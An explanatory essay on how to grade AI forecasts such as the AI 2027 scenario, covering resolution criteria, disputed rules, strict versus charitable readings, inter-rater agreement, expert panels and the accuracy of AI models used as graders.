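**The gap between jobs.** *The last Stanford estimate using 2026 data puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI at least 15% below that of their peers.* According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a relative decline of 16% since late 2022. This version is on course to come true, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in the August 2026 update of this study, known as "Canaries".

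The 19% in the update and the 19% fall in the number of young developers are different quantities that happen to match. The update covers all the most exposed occupations, not only software. It also compares the exposed group with its peers, so if the peers' employment had grown by 23%, there would be a 19% gap even if the exposed group had lost no jobs (1.23 × 0.81 ≈ 1). The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

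**Advertised jobs.** *In the last quarter of 2026, employers advertise at least 20% fewer software engineering jobs than in the second quarter of 2025.* On his blog, Vivek Haldar compared a chart of job postings from the financial firm Citadel with the Stanford results and found that they pointed in opposite directions, with the postings suggesting that AI was creating work. He explains that postings measure how many people companies want to hire, while payrolls count people already employed. The claim is failing on this version. This version is the weakest of the three because a rise in adverts for experienced engineers would hide a collapse in adverts for junior ones, and the growth in developers over 30 makes that quite plausible.

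The same prediction is failing on two versions and succeeding on one, and changing the starting date reverses the result of the first. A grader who waits until January 2027 to choose a version could reach either verdict. The grader should instead choose the headcount now, because it is closest to the prediction's wording, and publish the gap beside it. The final figures for the year will not arrive until 2027, and the household survey and payroll records may disagree.

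None of these versions requires AI to have caused the trouble, although the scenario's sentence implies that it did. Brynjolfsson told OPB that AI "is not the whole story", and technology companies had also hired heavily before late 2022 and cut back afterwards. OPB reports a survey in which 47% of recent graduates believed AI had already affected hiring in their field, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026) describes computer science students who feel like cannon fodder. Both are good evidence of anxiety, but they can't replace evidence that AI was the cause, because graduates who get no reply to an application can't see why.

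### When the criteria miss the meaning

The late-2026 chapter also contains a claim that the grading criteria changed. A trader on Manifold asked how the market's creator would judge "AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree", and why it wasn't already true. The creator answered that it would require an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer.

The creator's version is harder to satisfy than the sentence in AI 2027 in two ways. A degree teaches algorithms and operating systems, while a junior engineer also has to learn a company's code and find out what colleagues want. And the scenario claims that AIs have the ability, not that everyone agrees they have it. The creator's version also fits badly with the scenario, in which the leading AI of 2026 is still bad at simple tasks that take a long time. Traders at one point gave it 48%, but that is a forecast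 of the creator's question and provides little evidence about the sentence in AI 2027.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), uses revenue thresholds at prominent companies as its test for a crash. For example, Remmelt wins if Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%. Most of Marcus's 4% came from the possibility that one of the companies would collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, so he expected that if he lost, it would probably be for a reason unrelated to a crash.

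The choice of source can decide the answer even when everyone agrees on the subject. For 2026, Cotra predicted that Americans would be net positive about AI by 4 points, because a poll by David Shor had found optimists ahead by about that much. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which uses YouGov polls, gave a negative result about an 86% chance. Both forecasts could be right, because they rely on different polls.

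These cases are a good reason to treat a narrow question as evidence about a broad claim, not as a replacement for it. The claim still needs criteria written in advance, because someone will eventually have to pick a measure, and by then they will know how each poll came out. Forecasters can keep the original sentence beside the criteria and give a probability for each. If a forecaster gives 70% to "turmoil" and 40% to the 10% fall, readers can see how much she thinks the measure leaves out.

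### When the measure disappears

One of the survey's four questions about OpenAI's risk levels was whether the level for persuasion would rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and the organisers annulled the question. The other three levels rose. The median forecast of a rise was 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own.

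Annulling a question is the usual remedy, but it affects the score. The Brier score for the three remaining forecasts is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. If the organisers had instead resolved the persuasion question as no, reasoning that a level that no longer exists hasn't risen, the median forecast of 40% would have brought the average to 0.23, slightly better than answering 50%. Four questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the comparison shows why the rule for a vanished source has to be written before the outcome is known.

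Some question writers now decide in advance how to handle unclear cases. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which matches a question in the new survey, asks how quickly the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling. If METR replaces its tasks with a comparable set, the new set counts. If a model turns out to have trained on the test, its score can be adjusted or thrown out. Results don't count if a computer picks the best of many attempts, because human programmers can't do that. Models released in 2026 but tested later may count, at the resolver's discretion. If METR stops publishing, the resolver would calculate the doubling time from the record-setting models in the year before the latest one. Early in 2026, that method gave 3.7 months.

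Even rules written in advance may not settle a prediction if the outcome can't be measured. The best model at the end of 2025 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. If that doubled every three months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of 2026. But METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months, which METR might be unable to observe.

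AI benchmarks quickly stop being informative, as SWE-bench Verified did, and companies merge and rename things. In a Manifold market on events of 2026, a question about xAI selling shares to the public had to be amended in May to say that a sale by SpaceX would count if the two companies merged. Scenario writers should prefer sources that will outlast the forecast, such as payrolls and company accounts, and pair any benchmark with one of them. A benchmark is safe enough for a forecast about next year, but few of today's benchmarks will still be informative in 2030.

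### When people dispute a precise rule

The survey's revenue question, which Metaculus listed as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), specified a unit, a deadline and a list of companies. The answer was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast, and people argued about why the forecasts had been too low.

Cotra had forecast about $17 billion. She first thought she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total, which did come to roughly $17 billion and would have made her forecast almost perfect. Then she realised she must have multiplied the survey's 2024 figure of $4.7 billion. That figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI put the real value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

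The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 16/4.7, or about 3.4. Applied to the correct starting value, that gives about $22 billion. So the stale figure accounts for perhaps 40% of the miss, and the forecasters still underestimated growth, which was a factor of 4.8 in one year. This estimate assumes that they all reasoned from the figure in the survey. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations people gave for their answers, and 22 were too vague to show whether they had.

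The dispute is about what forecasters should learn from the miss. Nobody needed to reopen the resolution, and people could use the published question to find out what had gone wrong. If a scenario had said only that AI revenue "soars", it would have counted as a hit, and nobody would have discovered the old number.

The resolution can also be contested. In 2025 traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. The rules left the answer to a consensus of credible reporting. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket without a tie, and several news organisations called it a suit. Traders who had bet on yes thought they had won. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token, UMA, and they decided the answer was no.

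The market had an exact deadline and a source, and everyone had the photographs, but the rules didn't define a suit. Relying on news reports only moved the problem, because people could then argue about how many newspapers make a consensus. A clairvoyant would have had to ask what counted as a suit. The case shows the risk of relying on a source to interpret a vague word, but it isn't an argument against criteria in general, because one more sentence in the rules would probably have prevented the dispute.

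Similar trouble can arise when the source is a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on a long-running survey about AI, after a critic explained an error in how it treated a question that asked people to predict other people's later answers. It was clear how the question would be resolved, but readers had misinterpreted the forecasts.

Someone has to apply the rules, however careful they are. Lifland made the final decisions for the 2025 survey and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on its leaderboard. His colleague Romeo Dean moderated the copies of the questions on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. People with a stake in AI 2027 were therefore testing something close to its worldview, but written rules left them little room to favour it. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, and several results were unflattering.

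The graders did have discretion when the rules didn't cover a case. The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the original seven tasks, but the score they accepted, 1.13, came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If the model had scored 0.6 on the other two, about the best average a year earlier, its score on all seven would have been 0.98, and the forecasters would have overestimated progress instead of being almost exactly right. It might equally have scored higher on those two, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI could have beaten 1.13. Accepting the score was reasonable, but a sentence in the rules about incomplete tests would have removed the need for discretion.

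## Grading claims that never had criteria

Once a prediction's date has passed, it is too late to pre-register criteria for it. A grader can still choose the claims and decide what each one means before anyone looks up what happened. If she already knows the outcomes, she can split the work among different people, so that nobody decides both what a claim means and whether it came true.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to fourteen published documents about terrorism and about countries such as Iran, Iraq and Sudan. Nine came from Stratfor, a company that sells political analysis; three came from the defence publisher Jane's; and two were declassified American intelligence estimates. All mixed clear predictions with vague ones.

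### Listing the claims

Lehner and colleagues listed all 237 events that the documents predicted without conditions, and kept the original wording even when it was hopelessly vague. A complete list stops a grader from picking only the passages that resemble the news. How the grader splits sentences also affects the grades. One estimate stated that outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of either violence or stability in Iraq. When this was split into two claims, the one about violence was judged wrong and the one about stability right.

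The people who judged the outcomes never saw the documents or learned what the forecaster had expected. They received each event in the past tense and researched whether it had happened. *AI 2027* is too famous for this method to hide the source of its claims completely, but a grader could mix them with near-opposites. If one judge accepts both "AI agents were unreliable in 2025" and "companies came to rely on AI agents in 2025", the two claims are too vague to be very informative.

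The grader should then mark the claims that were already true at publication, since a hit on one of those gives almost no information. She can find them by checking each claim at two dates. If the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month in both March and August 2025, the claim about their price goes on a separate list.

### Writing both readings

Each remaining claim needs a strict reading and a charitable one, both written before anyone collects evidence. A critic could write the strict readings and a supporter the charitable ones. Either could veto the other's reading, but only by arguing from the text that no sensible reader in April 2025 would have understood the claim that way.

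A single verdict can hide which reading of a vague claim was graded. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "False in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric. That is a reasonable opinion, but a reader who thinks Amodei meant lines can't tell from the verdict whether he was right by that measure.

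A strict test that the grader invents afterwards has the same problem. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that MIT's Technology Review had predicted would be breakthroughs, and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. It contrasts this 10% with the success rate of more than 40% that an earlier paper gave Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts. The magazine may well have forecast worse, but a technology can be a breakthrough without $10 billion in sales. Grading the predictions again under a looser rule would have shown how much of the gap came from the sales test.

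### Measuring agreement

Several people should grade the list independently, including some who disagree with the scenario's authors. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which people rated the quality of intelligence reports. Single raters were unreliable, and dependable ratings required a group of at least three. The study measured judgements of quality, not outcomes, but grading a vague claim takes similar judgement.

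The share of claims on which two graders agree can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything true will agree often even if they choose their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ana, who admires a scenario, and Ben, who doesn't, grade the same twenty claims using the same readings:

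| | Ben: true | Ben: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: true | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Ana: false | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 15 of 20 claims, calling 12 true and 3 false, so p₀ = 0.75. Ana says "true" 75% of the time and Ben 70%, so by chance they would both say "true" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the claims and both say "false" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. That makes pₑ = 0.60, and kappa is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had called half the claims true, the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

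If the list also included ten claims that were already true at publication, and both graders marked them all true, agreement would rise to 25 out of 30, or 83%, and kappa to 0.44. But Ana and Ben would agree no more often on the claims that were in doubt. Kappa doesn't fully correct for easy claims, which is another reason to remove them first.

Kappa also doesn't show which way the graders lean, but the table does. Ana is more generous than Ben on three claims and harsher on two. If she had been more generous on all five, her liking for the scenario would be a likely explanation.

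Graders should calculate kappa separately for the strict and charitable readings. If they agree well within each reading but the two readings produce very different totals, the scenario's wording is the problem. If they disagree even when using the same reading, the evidence is unclear or someone is grading badly.

When two of Lehner and colleagues' raters both judged an event true or false, they agreed 79% of the time. The final verdicts were 115 true and 72 false. If the raters gave the two answers in about those proportions, kappa was roughly 0.56, which is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb.

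Honest mistakes affect the total too. Lehner and colleagues give the example of forecasts that come true 75% of the time. Graders who are right 90% of the time would report 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. For forecasts that come true 30% of the time, the same graders would report 34%. Such mistakes therefore make good forecasters look worse and bad ones look better.

### Three out of ten, or eight out of ten

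Here are ten claims from the 2025 chapters of *AI 2027*, with two readings of each. They illustrate several kinds of dispute and aren't a representative sample, so the totals aren't a grade for the scenario.

| Claim | Strict reading | Charitable reading | Strict | Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs function more like employees | Closer to staff than to tools, in most office work | Closer to staff than in 2024, in coding | Miss | Hit |
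| Agents take requests through Slack or Teams | Companies commonly assign work this way | People hand agents whole tasks by any route | Miss | Hit |
| Coding AIs look increasingly autonomous | Tasks they finish alone at least double in length | Some progress | Hit | Hit |
| Many companies fit agents into their work | Thousands of companies | Hundreds | Hit | Hit |
| Personal-assistant agents struggle to catch on | Few people use one regularly | Use falls short of the advertising | Hit | Hit |
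| Agents score 65% on OSWorld | Original test, by the end of August | Corrected test, a few weeks late | Miss | Hit |
| Agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | By the end of August | By the end of the year | Miss | Miss |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | In June | By the end of the year | Miss | Hit |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead | At least three months | At least two and a half months | Miss | Miss |
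| No more extreme incidents | None of any kind | None that users didn't help to provoke | Miss | Hit |

The scenario scores 3 out of 10 under strict grading and 8 out of 10 under charitable grading. Both totals belong in the headline, because either one alone would mislead. A supporter could cite only the charitable total and call the scenario 80% right, while a critic could cite only the strict total and call it 70% wrong.

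Three claims hold on both readings, two fail on both, and five depend on what the words mean or on how much delay a grader accepts, so the score ranges from three to eight. A person who claims nine hits would have to dispute a fact or one of the readings. The width of the range mostly reflects how loosely the scenario is worded. A forecaster whose ten claims scored between five and six would have written more clearly but wouldn't necessarily know more about AI.

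Two of the five disputes are about lateness and three are about meaning, so someone who cares about dates could reasonably reject the two late claims and accept the other three. Giving half credit to each disputed claim produces the midpoint of 5.5, but obscures this difference. The range therefore shouldn't be treated as a margin of error, with the truth probably near the middle.

The range also doesn't show how hard the claims were to get right. The three strict hits were fairly safe predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Matthew Barnett, who expected *AI 2027* to "look ~correct based on vibes until around 2029". But he didn't expect US economic growth to pass 15% in any year up to then, or US labour force participation to fall by more than half. A charitable score of 8 for the early chapters is roughly what he predicted, so it gives him no reason to change his mind about the later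 ones.

### What happened when analysts' forecasts were scored

Intelligence agencies also publish forecasts in prose, and a few researchers have scored them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used reports that fifteen Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. For 1,943 of those, the analysts had recorded a numerical probability in an internal version of the report, but the finished report gave the likelihood only in words. Two outside experts researched what had happened and divided the grading between them. Both graded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of those.

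The experts couldn't reach a clear verdict on 381 of the 1,943 forecasts, or about 20%, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. The raters for Lehner and colleagues left 50 of their 237 events undecided, or 21%. Professionals wrote the forecasts in both studies for people who had to make decisions, so the share for a scenario could easily be higher. In the same pair's follow-up to the first study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts, or 44%, couldn't be coded, which the pair attributed to imprecise language.

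The main analysis in the 2014 study dropped the unclear cases and 48 others, which left 1,514 forecasts. Of these, 94% pointed in the right direction, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes then put the unclear cases back, counting a partial occurrence as 0.75, a partial non-occurrence as 0.25 and an unknown outcome as 0.5. The score worsened only to 0.090, so the good result didn't depend on leaving those cases out. Someone grading an AI scenario should also show whether the result depends on leaving out the unclear predictions.

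They could do this because the probabilities were already on file. Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options that Barnes, who directed the division at the time, had given its analysts a fixed set of phrases with matching numbers, so that "very unlikely" meant 10%. So Barnes was helping to grade his own division, though he didn't decide the outcomes.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied that the forecasts may have been easy, since more than half earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0 or 0.01. Experts had rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but only after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" They recommended rating difficulty beforehand to avoid hindsight bias. Nobody can do that now for the 2025 claims in *AI 2027*. Checking whether a claim was already true on April 3, 2025 is a safer filter than judging its difficulty,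 because the check relies on dated facts rather than opinion.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Barnes's list of phrases followed the example of Sherman Kent, who made his chart of probability words because of an embarrassment in 1951. The CIA's Board of National Estimates had approved a report calling an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

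No attack came in 1951, so the member who meant 20% would get a Brier score of 0.04 and the one who meant 80% would get 0.64, even though their forecast was the same sentence. A later survey, the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, suggests that the phrase stayed unclear. Only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officials gave a figure within ten points of their own group's most common answer.

Kent's chart put "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%, each with a margin. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted because they valued phrases such as "may well" for their flavour. Writers of forecasting documents similarly complained to Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity limited what they could express. A scenario writer could fairly say the same about the phrase "like an employee". But Kent's experience is a warning to anyone who relies on what a team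 meant, because four people can agree on a sentence and each have something different in mind.

Kent wanted writers to use agreed words for probabilities. Lehner and colleagues studied documents whose writers hadn't, and asked several readers to infer each event's probability from the text, regardless of their own beliefs. One reader's inferred probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62, but the readers broadly agreed on which events were more likely according to the documents. This method wouldn't work well for *AI 2027*, because a reader would infer a high probability from a flat statement, even about a detail the team considered unlikely. Graders of a narrative forecast can count hits, but they can't calculate Brier scores that reflect the writers' own probabilities.

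### Asking a panel

When a claim is so broad that no list of measures seems to capture it, a panel of experts can vote on it instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert in the institute's long-running survey gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

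The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody publishes statistics on that, so somebody has to judge, and a vote by many people is better than one person's ruling. A vote also produces a percentage, so if 55% of a panel said that AIs had functioned more like employees in 2025, readers would learn that the claim was borderline, which the words "fairly accurate" don't convey.

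A large panel cancels out errors only if its members make them independently. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same flattering benchmark, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will do no better than a single expert. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same tools, so their errors are probably partly correlated. Economists or employers on the panel might make different mistakes, and publishing each group's vote separately would show whether one group was deciding the result.

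The choice of options can bias a panel too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises a question about whether panelists at the end of 2030 will choose a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress. The critic considers even the slow scenario extremely aggressive and close to AGI. If progress turned out slower than all three, panelists would still have to pick "slow", and the vote would make that scenario look accurate.

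That question also caused the misunderstanding that led the Forecasting Research Institute to reword its report. The average expert thought that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", not that rapid progress had a 23% chance of happening. An expert who was certain that 2030 would be a borderline case, with 23% of panelists calling it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance that every panelist would call it rapid and a 77% chance that none would. A forecast of a panel's verdict combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panelists. For a claim whose date has passed, graders can avoid this by asking the panel directly what happened.

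### AI models as graders

The AI 2027 Tracker has 53 claims. If three people graded each claim on two readings, they would have to reach 318 verdicts. Bosse and colleagues had an expert carefully resolve forecasting questions with AI assistance, which took 13 minutes per question on average. At that speed, the 318 verdicts would take about 69 hours, and vague claims would probably take longer.

To automate the job, Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, research the answers to 1,499 questions. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also voted on the 131 questions where the three disagreed. The expert checked a random 100 of the answers and found four errors, from which the team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time, but the AI system and the expert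 had a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of roughly 0.9. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports a similar error rate, under 5%, for questions that its researchers wrote from news articles and checked with an AI search service.

These rates don't carry over to vague claims. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 questions and kept about 11% of them. To be kept, a question had to get the top rating for lack of ambiguity and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve it. The error rate therefore applies to questions such as whether a regulator will approve a named drug by December 31. A claim such as "AIs function more like employees" would have been excluded.

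The errors also suggest that AI graders are weakest at declining to give a verdict, which vague claims often require. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, and the system annulled only one of them. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, but a grader that almost never answers "undecided" would grade the five disputed claims in the ten-claim table as hits or misses.

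When Ajeya Cotra used two models to help grade her own loosely worded predictions, one of them inferred that an event had probably happened but gone undocumented. Bosse and colleagues found agents making the opposite mistake, concluding that something hadn't happened because a search turned up nothing. That inference is safe for an American attack on Greenland, but not for an obscure addition to a sanctions list or a claim about how a few thousand companies use Slack.

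Changing the prompt also changed the answers. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. Those questions were clear, but for a vague claim the prompt would in effect determine the reading, so whoever wrote it could push the verdict either way. A grader using AI should give the model the strict and charitable readings as separate questions, allow "undecided" as an answer, and publish the prompts. She should also check by hand any "no" based only on a search that found nothing.
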